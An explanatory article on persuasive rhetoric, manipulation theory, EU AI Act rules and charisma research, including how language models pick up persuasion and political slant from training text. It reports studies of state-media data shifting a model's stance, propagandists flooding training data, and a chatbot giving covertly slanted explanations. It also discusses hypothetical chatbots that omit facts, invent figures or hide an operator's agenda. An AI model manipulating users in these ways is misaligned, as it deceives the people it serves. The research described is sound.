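# Persuasive rhetoric learned from human text, and how the persuasiveness of AI is measured

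## What rhetoric is and what a language model learns from text

Rhetoric is the art of persuading people with language, and the study of how such persuasion works. Greek teachers were writing manuals of it before Aristotle, and lawyers, politicians, preachers and advertisers have practised it since. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous collections of human text, much of it written to persuade. A model may therefore have learned rhetorical techniques along with grammar and general knowledge. Researchers have been testing whether models can use those techniques, whether people change their minds after talking to a model, and whether the techniques are the reason when they do.

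### Aristotle's three appeals

In his *Rhetoric*, written in the fourth century BCE, Aristotle defined rhetoric as the ability to see what could persuade in any given case. He named three means of persuasion that speakers can build into the speech itself: their own character, the emotions of the audience, and the argument. Modern teachers call these ethos, pathos and logos, and have somewhat broadened his definitions, as the introduction to the translation *Aristotle On Rhetoric* (2025) notes.

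Ethos is the character that a speaker projects. Aristotle thought that people believe a credible person more readily, especially where certainty is impossible and opinions divide. To seem credible, a speaker has to display good sense, good character and good will towards the audience. A politician who opens by admitting that her plan will raise her own taxes along with everyone else's is trying to earn that kind of trust. Aristotle insisted that the effect must come from what the speaker says, and he excluded prior reputation from the art of rhetoric. By that definition, a machine with no biography can also have ethos.

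Pathos persuades through the hearers' emotions, because people judge differently when they feel friendly than when they feel hostile. Aristotle defined each emotion and used the definition to work out how a speaker could arouse it. He defined anger as a painful desire for revenge after an undeserved slight to oneself or to those close to one. A prosecutor who wants an angry jury will therefore describe the defendant's act as an insult to people like the jurors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Aristotle's Rhetoric* points out that this account ties emotion closely to belief. The jurors become angry because they have come to think that somebody slighted them.

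Logos is the argument, and it takes two forms. In an argument from example, the speaker reasons from a familiar case to a similar one. For instance, a speaker might argue that Dionysius is planning to make himself a despot because he is asking for a bodyguard, as Peisistratus and Theagenes both did before they became despots. The other form, the enthymeme, is a short deduction that often leaves a premise for the audience to supply. To show that Dorieus won a contest with a crown for a prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games, because everyone knows that the prize there is a crown.

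Aristotle's account of rhetoric included arguments that only seem to prove their point, since these persuade as well as sound ones when nobody notices the flaw. But he complained that earlier manuals taught speakers to stir up pity and anger "outside the subject". This is an early version of the modern worry about manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning.

### How a language model comes to write

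A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are usually billions of adjustable numbers.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program gives the model a passage from the collection, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. By the end, the model can continue almost any kind of text, so it can turn the opening line of a recipe into a recipe, or that of a sermon into something like a sermon. It learns to do this without anyone labeling the sermons as persuasive or explaining how they work.

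After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers train it to answer them by giving it examples of good replies, or by scoring its replies and adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. A chatbot's helpful tone and its tendency to refuse certain requests come largely from this stage. A developer could use the same methods to make a model more or less persuasive.

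Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user, or the company that runs the chatbot, writes an instruction such as "write a speech for a rally against the new bypass", and the model generates text to fit it. A prompt can only draw on what the model learned in training, but it can bring out abilities that the model does not show by default. If a chatbot writes a poor speech, its training text may have contained few good ones, post-training may have made its style blander, or the prompt may not have asked for oratory.

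### What the text collections contain

Developers train language models on general text from web pages (including news, blogs and forum discussions), books and conversations, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). The companies behind the leading commercial models mostly keep their exact collections private, so researchers study open collections that other developers have assembled from web crawls.

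*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful breakdown here. It uses the English part of HPLT v2, an open collection of web documents that an automatic classifier has sorted by register, the linguist's term for a type of text associated with a particular kind of situation.

| Kind of text | Typical contents | Tokens (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
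| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | Opinionated texts, religious sermons | 416 |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 |
| How-to and instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
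| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

Persuasive text is plentiful here, but most of it is sales copy and opinion. Advertising and commercial pages are about thirteen times as large as the whole spoken category, which mixes speeches with interviews, so speeches make up less than 32 billion tokens. That could still be a lot, since 32 billion tokens would fill some 300,000 books at roughly 100,000 tokens each. The labels are a classifier's guesses, and a document can have several or none, so the figures are only reliable as orders of magnitude.

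Other languages have a different mix. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor collection of about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Informational persuasion accounts for 31% of its German documents, 32% of its French ones and 37% of its Czech ones, and much of it is product description written to sell. In some smaller languages, much of the text is religious. Sermons and religious blogs make up 34% of the Sanskrit documents. In up to 25 languages, more than half of the documents come from biblical websites, and in Chokwe, a Bantu language, 98% do. A model that learned Chokwe from this collection alone would learn it almost entirely from scripture and writing about scripture.

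Propaganda is harder to count because no classifier label corresponds to it neatly. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) used the publisher as a proxy. They searched FineWeb's collections of web text in English and many other languages for the sites of news outlets that governments own, operate or heavily influence, and extracted 118 million articles. These outlets supplied 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Their share is far higher in languages with little text on the web, such as Turkmen (8.3%) and Uyghur (17.8%).

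The state-media count includes editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC, so it isn't a measure of propaganda. Only 58.5% of the Uyghur state-media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages, come from outlets under state control. Li and colleagues also report that state-controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93% of English state-media pages between 2013 and 2025. They attribute the steep final climb to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. Multiplying these percentages by state media's share of all English pages shows that controlled outlets went from about 0.14% of English pages to about 0.18%.

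Even a small share of the training text can affect what a model writes. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues, compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, another open collection, with news that the Chinese state scripts or curates. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24%. The team then continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on such news. After as few as 6,400 documents, the altered model's answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original's nearly 80% of the time.

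Commercial models seem to have been trained on the same material. Given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, they produced the second half 3–10% of the time, which matched or exceeded their rate for ordinary web phrases. Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, later repeated the test on newer models and found substantially higher rates. These results are good evidence that models learn wording and political stance from their training text, but much weaker evidence about rhetorical skill, since a flat sentence praising the government would count as favourable just as a stirring one would.

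Some propagandists now appear to write text to influence language models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, cites investigations of the Pravda network, a Russian operation that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to reach human readers. In response, the model's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their training data, which to their knowledge no developer had done before.

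More routine filtering also affects how much persuasive text a model learns from. Myntti and colleagues trained small models on one kind of text each and gave them standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, none of which measured persuasiveness. The model trained on opinion pieces came fourth best. The one trained on advertising was among the worst, and the one trained on speeches and interviews also scored poorly. A developer who selects text by such scores could therefore keep opinion pieces and discard speeches without considering rhetoric.

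### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The claim that chatbots can sway the public depends on three separate questions: whether a model can reproduce the techniques in the speeches it was trained on, whether the resulting text changes what people believe, and whether it does so outside an experiment. The presence of speeches in the training text is not enough to establish the claim.

A reader or a classifier can judge from the text alone whether a model has reproduced persuasive rhetoric. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), for example, presents a dataset in which people compared pairs of short texts and judged how much more persuasive the language of one was than the other. The source material included clickbait, news articles with labelled propaganda techniques, and conversations in which one person asked another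 to give to charity. These judgements are about wording, and a person can find a passage's style highly persuasive without changing her mind.

Aristotle observed that speeches built on enthymemes draw louder applause than speeches built on examples, yet the two persuade equally well. He also compared the orator to a physician, who can have full command of medicine and still not heal every patient. An audience may be too partisan or stubborn to persuade, or may already agree.

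Researchers usually test whether a text changes beliefs by running a randomized experiment. They randomly assign people to receive either the persuasive message or something else, then ask everyone the same questions about their beliefs. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to the message.

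In such a study, the persuader is the person or model trying to change a view, and the persuadee is the person whose view the researchers measure. A model with poor rhetorical technique could still persuade, since even a dull list of relevant facts might change a persuadee's mind. A measured change of belief therefore does not by itself show that ethos, pathos or any other rhetorical device produced it.

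A real effect in an experiment also doesn't establish what happens elsewhere. Participants have agreed to take part, often for pay, and they usually read the whole message because the task requires it. A voter at home may never open the chatbot, may close it after two lines, or may hear the opposite case from a relative that evening. A ten-minute experiment could also understate the influence of an assistant that someone has consulted daily for a year and come to trust. To draw a conclusion about public opinion from an experimental result, researchers therefore also need to know how many people see the message and how much of its effect remains weeks or months later.

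## Persuasion, manipulation and propaganda told apart

A randomized experiment can show that a message changed people's minds, but not whether it did so fairly. The same measured effect could come from a sound argument, a lie or a threat. Philosophers and lawyers have tried to separate these forms of influence, and they disagree most about manipulation.

### The neighbouring terms

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) explains persuasion, coercion and deception through the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. If she points out that summer shoppers stay out later, so late shifts would bring in more commission, she is persuading them. Offering overtime pay is also persuasion in the paper's sense, because the staff can weigh the offer and turn it down. Threatening to sack anyone who refuses is coercion, because it leaves people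 without an acceptable alternative. If she lacks the power to carry out that threat, she is deceiving them, since deception means causing somebody to hold a false belief.

Persuasion in the narrow sense means giving people reasons they can reflect on and evaluate, while the broad sense covers almost any way of changing someone's mind. Experimenters who report a persuasive effect use the broad sense, because they count any change the message caused, whether or not it offered good reasons.

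Manipulation interferes with how a person makes up her mind, so she often can't understand her situation or explain afterwards why she gave in, as a coerced person can. Manipulators can lie, but they can also use the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate. The surgeon could equally have said that it has a 10% fatality rate, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival figure. Philosophers dispute whether choosing the wording for that reason is manipulation.

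Propaganda is organised communication through which a government, party or other sponsor tries to win a mass audience over to its own ends. It can consist of truths, lies or a mixture, so even an accurate leaflet can be part of a propaganda campaign. It differs from manipulation in having a campaign behind it. A man who lies to his wife about money manipulates her without making propaganda.

A demagogue seeks political power by claiming to speak for the people against some enemy, and by playing on fear, resentment or prejudice rather than arguing about policy. A ministry can produce propaganda without any demagogue, often in flat official prose like the Chinese state news in the training collections. Demagogues don't need a propaganda organisation, and they may believe everything they say.

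### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions, meaning influence that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness in how the person decides, such as the tendency to give extra weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Tailoring the influence to one person's weaknesses makes it more worrying, but influence that isn't tailored can also be manipulative.

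Susser and colleagues illustrate their definition of manipulation with two stories about a martini lover. In one, friends parade drinks in front of her although she shouldn't drink. She can see what they are doing, so if she gives in, the decision is still hers. In the other, her friends want her to drink less, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though she made a better decision, because she could not take account of a plan she didn't know about.

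One objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that people also call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulation, and these usually happen in the open. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who gives in to an open guilt trip was either coerced or acted on a bad reason. This keeps the definition consistent but excludes some of the most familiar examples.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that it is unclear what must be out in the open for an influence not to count as hidden. Few smokers know the psychology that makes a graphic warning on a cigarette packet effective, yet the warning does not seem hidden. Susser and colleagues answer that smokers can tell roughly why the warning is there and how it works, and that this is enough. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings in order to turn smokers into drinkers.

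Another account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this covers only influence that skips deliberation altogether, as subliminal advertising is popularly (and probably wrongly) thought to do. It would exclude guilt trips, which work through deliberation. It would also exclude a speech in which an unbelieving candidate quotes scripture to seem devout, since religious voters have to infer that he shares their values.

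A looser definition counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would include dressing up for a job interview, or asking someone to imagine being treated the way she treats others. Philosophers could avoid this by treating some emotional appeals as rational, but they would then have to say which ones, which is close to the original question of which influences are manipulative.

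For this reason, several philosophers describe manipulation as corrupting a person's reasoning. According to Massimo Renzo, the manipulator exploits someone's capacity to respond to reasons so that they respond badly. On the related trickery account, the manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, attention to the wrong thing, or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Iago does all of this to Othello. Nagging is also hard for trickery accounts to explain, because a parent whose teenager nags for a phone knows what is going on. Some philosophers therefore treat trickery and pressure as two kinds of manipulation, while Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a loose cluster of cases with no single defining feature.

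*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of persuasion, rational and manipulative, specifically for the output of AI systems. Rationally persuasive output is likely to shape what people believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Neither definition refers to anyone's intentions or requires the influence to be hidden, so a researcher can apply both to a transcript without knowing who wrote the instructions.

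El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. It is also unclear when using a mental shortcut, such as taking a doctor's word, becomes exploiting one. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's view that simple heuristics can serve people better than long analysis when the situation is uncertain.

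### Four test cases

Suppose a town is about to vote on building a flood barrier. A councillor's honest speech about the night her neighbour drowned leaves the audience frightened and angry. A chatbot politely gives a voter accurate facts about the cost of the barrier but omits the damage the barrier would prevent. A second chatbot does the same but invents some of its figures. A third gives sound arguments against the barrier without revealing that its operator told it to oppose the project.

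Applying the three accounts to these cases gives the following verdicts.

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Corrupting reason | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, emotional speech | No | No, if the fear fits the danger | No, if the emotion is relevant |
| True but one-sided facts | Only if the slant is hidden | Yes, if the omissions are meant to mislead | Unclear |
| Facts, some invented | Yes, if the deceit is deliberate | Yes, on most versions | Yes |
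| Sound arguments, undisclosed instruction | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |

The accounts largely agree that the councillor's speech is not manipulative, though it depends heavily on pathos. Her audience can see that she wants to move them, and fear is a reasonable response to a flood that killed someone. El-Sayed and colleagues also accept that relevant emotions belong in good decision-making. The verdict could change if she described a drowning unrelated to flood defences, the kind of irrelevant appeal that Aristotle complained about.

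The one-sided chatbot is harder to judge because everything it says is accurate. If the voter asked for the case against the barrier, she knows she has heard only one side. If she asked for a neutral summary, the slant is hidden and she will weigh the costs without the benefits. The chatbot seems to fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion, since its facts are relevant and true, but it also seems to fit their definition of manipulation if an omission can misrepresent. They acknowledge that rational persuasion can cause harm when people lack important information, as when someone persuades you to give a child a nutritious meal and neither of you knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

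Almost everyone would condemn the invented figures, but a strict bypassing account would not count them as manipulation, because the voter may reason faultlessly from a false number. Susser and colleagues count a hidden influence as manipulation only if somebody intended to hide it. By their definition, an operator who tells the chatbot to make up figures manipulates the voter. If the model produces them by mistake (known as hallucination), nobody has manipulated her, although she ends up with the same false belief. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition contains no exception for such mistakes.

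The accounts differ most on the undisclosed instruction. For Susser and colleagues it is manipulation, because the voter would treat the arguments differently if she knew that someone wanted her to vote no. El-Sayed and colleagues don't list concealment among the means of manipulation, so sound arguments would normally count as rational persuasion. One could reply that a chatbot posing as neutral misrepresents information about itself. If a hidden purpose is what makes a message manipulative, though, a classifier that reads only the words can't detect the manipulation, because the same words would be honest advocacy in a chat window with a label disclosing that purpose.

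### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator. The copy of the article that artificialintelligenceact.eu carried in August 2026 has the same wording on techniques and their effects. In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, the Commission divides the article into four conditions:

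1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The purpose or effect of these techniques is to distort people's behaviour materially. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

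All four conditions must hold at once. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

The legal idea of manipulation covers more than hidden influence. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, extends it to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. The Commission also draws on EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. A one-sided stream of true facts could therefore still be manipulative. Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban, and legitimate advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

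The requirement of significant harm probably excludes much political persuasion. If a chatbot misleads a voter about the flood barrier, she may cast a vote she would not otherwise have cast. A regulator would still have to show that significant harm was likely to follow, and the recital emphasizes harms to health and financial interests.

The invented figures might also fall outside the ban because, according to the European Commission, incidental hallucination may not count as deception. This applies particularly if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system is not meant for or used in sensitive contexts such as elections. A chatbot that advises voters would have difficulty meeting that last condition.

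The Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. That duty does not cover the AI's instructions, so a chatbot could say it is an AI and still conceal that its operator told it to oppose the barrier.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU AI Act. "Harmful manipulation" is one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and loss of human control. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

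This is broader than Article 5 because it covers what a model could enable, so a developer has to consider the risk before anyone has made a harmful decision. It also lists persuasion as a means, alongside deception. A model that could sway millions of people with accurate but carefully selected claims might therefore fall under the code even if no individual conversation broke the law.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

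The first proposal for Article 5 covered only subliminal techniques whose makers intended to change behaviour. After amendments from the European Parliament, the final text also covers systems that merely have that effect, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts. The Commission explicitly includes AI systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, such as a model that learns manipulative techniques because its training data contain many instances of them. The developer of such a model could not defend itself simply by saying that it never intended the manipulation. But the ban should not apply if the behaviour was incidental and the developer had taken proper precautions against foreseeable harm.

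Philosophers are more divided on whether manipulation requires intent. Susser and colleagues say it does, because manipulation implies a manipulator. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate by trying to get her way while being reckless about how she does it. Michael Klenk's account is based on a similar carelessness, in which the influencer disregards whether his method shows people any genuine reason to do what he wants. This account fits AI fairly well, because a company that trained a chatbot to win agreement, without caring how it did so, could count as manipulative even if nobody there wanted to deceive anyone.

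Robert Noggle's trickery account, the main example in Werner (2024), *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, makes the influencer's intention part of the definition of manipulation. Influence counts as manipulation only if the influencer himself thinks the belief or emotion he is inducing is faulty. This has the odd result that a demagogue who sincerely shares the hatred he spreads would not be manipulating his audience. The test is also hard to apply to a language model, because it is unclear whether a model regards any emotion as fitting or unfitting. Other trickery theorists ask whether the emotion is in fact appropriate, which doesn't depend on who wrote the speech.

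AI already seems to influence people without clear intent. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* reports on a 2026 study led by the Oxford Internet Institute. The researchers recreated a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts, and found that its explanations were more supportive of pro-life posts than of pro-choice ones. They removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single line telling Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". That line does not mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have intended the slant, and readers of the explanations would have no way of seeing it.

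Whether a model's imitation of a demagogue counts as persuasion, manipulation or propaganda depends mainly on how people use the text. A novelist may ask for a rabble-rousing speech for one of her characters and get one that uses every technique demagogues use, but nobody is trying to steer her. If a campaign publishes the same speech as its own, the intent to steer the audience comes from the campaign. El-Sayed and colleagues cover this use too, because they include generated text that one person uses word for word to persuade another.

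The difficult case is a model that answers a request for advice with demagoguery nobody asked for. For Susser and colleagues this would not be manipulation, since nobody intended it. It could be manipulation for El-Sayed and colleagues, and under EU law the answer would depend on the likely harm and the developer's precautions. Susser and colleagues add that manipulation, like deception, has to succeed. Speech that doesn't affect its audience's decisions is at most a "manipulative practice", their term for a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

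## Charisma as a set of techniques that can be taught

People describe demagogues and admired reformers alike as charismatic, and often treat the word as an explanation of why audiences followed them. The sociologist Max Weber took the word from the Greek for "gift" and applied it to leaders who appeared to have "supernatural, superhuman, or at least specifically exceptional powers or qualities" (quoted in *Just Words?*, Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues, 2021). In this sense charisma depends on followers as well as leaders, because a leader has it only if other people find them exceptional.

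John Antonakis, a leadership researcher at the University of Lausanne, has spent much of his career trying to make charisma less mysterious. In 2016 he and three co-authors defined it as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". *The Charismulator*, a paper on charisma training in virtual reality, uses the same definition. A signal here is something a leader visibly does, partly to communicate.

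Only the second kind of charisma can be counted in a text. A transcript doesn't show whether listeners found the speaker exceptional, so researchers who wanted to measure charisma as followers see it gave the followers questionnaires. But the answers also depend on other things, such as how well the organisation is doing, so a link between rated charisma and good results may only mean that people call successful leaders charismatic. A coder can mark signals in a transcript without knowing what happened afterwards, and researchers can then test whether the signals have any effect. However, a speech can contain many signals without inspiring anyone.

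### The twelve tactics

Antonakis and his co-authors have identified twelve charismatic leadership tactics, nine verbal and three of delivery. The table gives the purpose of each verbal tactic and expands the plain sentence "The council should build the flood barrier" into a speech, adding one tactic per row. The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is the finished speech.

| Tactic | Intended effect | Words added |
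|---|---|---|
| Story or anecdote | Gives listeners a picture to remember and a moral | "On the night of the last flood, my neighbour sat on her kitchen table until four in the morning." |
| Sentiments of the group | Makes the speaker seem like one of the audience | "You know that fear, because you lie awake when it rains, just as I do." |
| Rhetorical question | Makes listeners look for the answer | "How many more winters are we going to spend like that?" |
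| Moral conviction | Directs attention to what is right | "It is wrong to leave people in danger when we know how to protect them." |
| Contrast | Sets what to do against what not to do | "We can pay for a barrier once, or pay for flood damage every few years." |
| Metaphor | Simplifies the message and makes it easy to recall | "The barrier is a seat belt for the whole town." |
| Three-part list | Gives an impression of completeness | "It will protect our homes, our shops and our school." |
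| Ambitious goal | Gives followers a target | "The council should build it, and finish it before next winter." |
| Confidence in the goal | Persuades followers that they can reach it | "We raised the money for the new school in a year, so we can do this too." |

The three delivery tactics are body gestures, facial expressions and an animated tone of voice. The speaker might hold her hand at the height the water reached, look frightened as she describes the night, and slow down before the question.

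Much of this fits Aristotle's account of persuasion. Expressing moral conviction shows good character, speaking for the group's feelings shows good will, and citing the success with the school is an argument from example.

The rewriting also added reasons, such as the cost of repeated floods, that might have persuaded a listener even if stated dully. To measure the effect of the tactics alone, an experiment has to compare speeches with the same content.

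### Training people to use them

In *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (2011), Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti trained people in two studies. In the first, they randomly assigned 34 middle managers at a large Swiss company to immediate training or to a control group that trained later. At a five-hour workshop, the managers learned the tactics, watched film scenes and practised short speeches. They took home transcripts of speeches by Martin Luther King and Jesse Jackson, and each drew up a personal plan and discussed it with the trainer. About ten colleagues rated each manager before the workshop and three months after it. The researchers asked the trained managers not to tell these colleagues about the workshop.

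On a scale from 0 to 4, the trained managers' average charisma rating rose from 2.46 to 2.99. The control group's also rose, from 2.49 to 2.88, perhaps because the second questionnaire used a different answer scale that the researchers then converted. The trained managers gained only 0.14 points more than the control group. The researchers put the effect at 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), which they call close to medium. They could detect it statistically only after adjusting for each manager's earlier rating.

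The second study looked at the tactics directly. Forty-one MBA students each gave a four-minute speech announcing an unpopular decision to their staff, took a 20-hour course, and gave the same speech again six weeks later. They used 24% of the twelve tactics the first time and 48% the second. Skills that the course had not taught, such as clear pronunciation and logical structure, also improved, so the students probably gained something from practice alone. The study had no control group, so the researchers used the improvement in these skills to estimate the effect of practice. Allowing for practice reduced the estimated effect of training on the tactics from 0.57 to 0.35 in standardised units.

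One coder scored all the early speeches and another scored all the later ones, so if the second coder was more lenient, some of the apparent learning is due to the change of coder. In a trial on six other speakers, the two had agreed on about 85% of their judgements.

A separate group of 135 students watched the speeches without knowing the purpose of the study. They rated speakers who used more of the tactics as more competent, more trustworthy and more like leaders. The researchers did not ask the students whether they accepted the unpopular decision, which would have tested persuasion.

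Counting these tactics takes judgement, because coders counted a tactic only if the speaker used it well. Antonakis and colleagues describe two speakers who used tactics badly. One, a student, compared his company to an eagle that had lost a wing to gunfire but would fly on with the other. The other, Phil Davison, showed so much emotion in a 2010 speech seeking a nomination for county treasurer that journalists called him "crazed". The video went viral, and the researchers now show it to trainees as a warning.

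A 2026 replication by Klüser and colleagues partly supports the training result. FORRT's *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the study's outcome as "mixed". Leaders again used significantly more tactics after training, and followers generally rated them more highly, but on some measures ratings did not rise steadily as leaders used more tactics.

### What charismatic speeches have changed

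The training studies mostly measured impressions of the speaker, so the best evidence that the tactics can alter behaviour comes from the experiments in *Just Words?*, which measured what listeners did.

In November 2013, a hospital in Birmingham needed about 30,000 letters for a Christmas appeal on behalf of children who would be spending the holiday there. The researchers hired temporary workers through an agency to put the letters into envelopes at home. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. They collected their materials in groups of about eight, and before they left, a professional actor gave a five-minute speech about the importance of the work. Whole groups were the unit of random assignment, with five groups in each of three conditions:

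- Workers in the baseline condition heard a standard speech and received a fixed £28.40.
- Workers in the incentive condition heard the same speech and received the same sum, plus 12p for every envelope beyond the first 220.
- Workers in the charisma condition received the fixed sum and heard a speech with more of the tactics.

The standard speech was decent, with 16 verbal tactics in 41 sentences. The charismatic speech had 44 in 48 sentences, and about six times as many expressive gestures and facial expressions. Antonakis and colleagues matched the two for word count, information and strength of moral conviction. Videos of both are on the University of Lausanne's *Experiments on Charisma* page.

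Workers in the baseline condition completed 231 envelopes on average. Those with the financial incentive completed 278, or 20% more, and those who heard the charismatic speech completed 271, or 17% more. The two increases were statistically indistinguishable. The speech did well by comparison, because the incentive was close to the highest rate the researchers thought the job could pay without losing money. The speech also reduced the cost of each letter from 12.3p to 10.5p. Checks on three envelopes from each worker found no loss of quality.

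The experiment was small, with 106 workers. If workers in the same session influenced one another, the evidence for the charisma effect falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056, against 0.05). An actor also gave the speech live, to a room full of workers, for a sympathetic cause, and any of these conditions might have been necessary for it to work.

To explore this, the researchers ran three laboratory experiments with students in Lausanne, using a standard test of cooperation known as a public-goods game. Four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool pays 0.4 points to every player, including the one who contributed it. A player's payoff for the round is therefore

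payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions of all four players.

A player who contributes a point loses 0.6 points, but the group gains 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 points instead of 20, but any one player would end with even more by keeping her points while the others contribute. Before the first of ten rounds, the players watched a video of an actor urging them to contribute.

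| Experiment | Players | Average contribution, plain speech | Average contribution, charismatic speech | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched alone | 436, including a no-speech group | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11% | 0.35 |
| Watched alone, contributions also raised money for a children's hospital | 300 | 13.6 | 13.9 | 2% | 0.77 |
| Same charity, watched together | 228 | 13.6 | 16.1 | 19% | 0.03 |

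The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two speeches were equally effective. Only the third experiment gives good evidence of a difference. In the first experiment, players who saw no speech contributed 7.9 points, significantly fewer than those who saw the charismatic speech.

Antonakis and colleagues suggest that watching together gives people a sense of shared identity, which helps them keep cooperating when contributions would normally decline. In the third experiment, the gap in contributions between the two speeches was small in the first round and grew later. Players' initial guesses about what others would contribute did not differ significantly between the speeches, so the charismatic speech doesn't seem to have worked mainly by making players more optimistic about each other. But the researchers ran the experiments months apart, and the evidence that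 the effect differed between the second and third is weak (p is about 0.10). The hypothesis that a shared audience matters is plausible but needs a direct test.

A replication of the envelope experiment also suggests that the setting matters. In *Effects of charismatic leadership and rewards on individual performance* (2020), Meslec, Curseu and colleagues replaced the live speeches with videos. Among 118 participants, rewards again improved performance, but charisma did not. They then ran a study with 274 people, making sure that the workers shared a culture with those the charity helped. Antonakis and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that charisma on video can increase effort after all.

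### Effort and cooperation compared with belief

None of these experiments shows that charisma changes what people believe. A worker may have thought all along that sick children deserve a good Christmas, and stuffed 40 more envelopes because the speech gave her energy or made her want to please the speaker. About 300 other people watched videos of the two envelope speeches online and rated the charismatic speaker as more charismatic, but they did not find the work more meaningful or report different emotions. If the workers reacted the same way, the speech raised their output without changing their view of the job, and it is hard to say that pathos was the reason.

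Engelbert, van Elk and colleagues (2022) tested persuasion more directly in *The effect of charismatic leaders on followers' memory, error detection, persuasion*. They theorized that charisma makes people think less carefully, because listeners who trust a leader don't feel the need to check what the leader says. Trained actors, one male and one female, gave talks on climate change and sustainability in either a charismatic or a neutral style. The messages being tested were emotionally neutral facts, so the charisma was in the surrounding speech.

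In the first experiment, with 100 people, those who heard a charismatic speaker were no worse at spotting false information, but they later recognised fewer of the speaker's messages. The second, with 140 people, was designed to detect charismatic persuasion, but charisma did not make factual messages more persuasive or listeners more generous. Both samples were small, and with about 70 people per speaking style, the second experiment could have missed a modest persuasive effect. Neutral facts may also have been a poor test of charisma, since speakers mostly use it to win support for values and goals.

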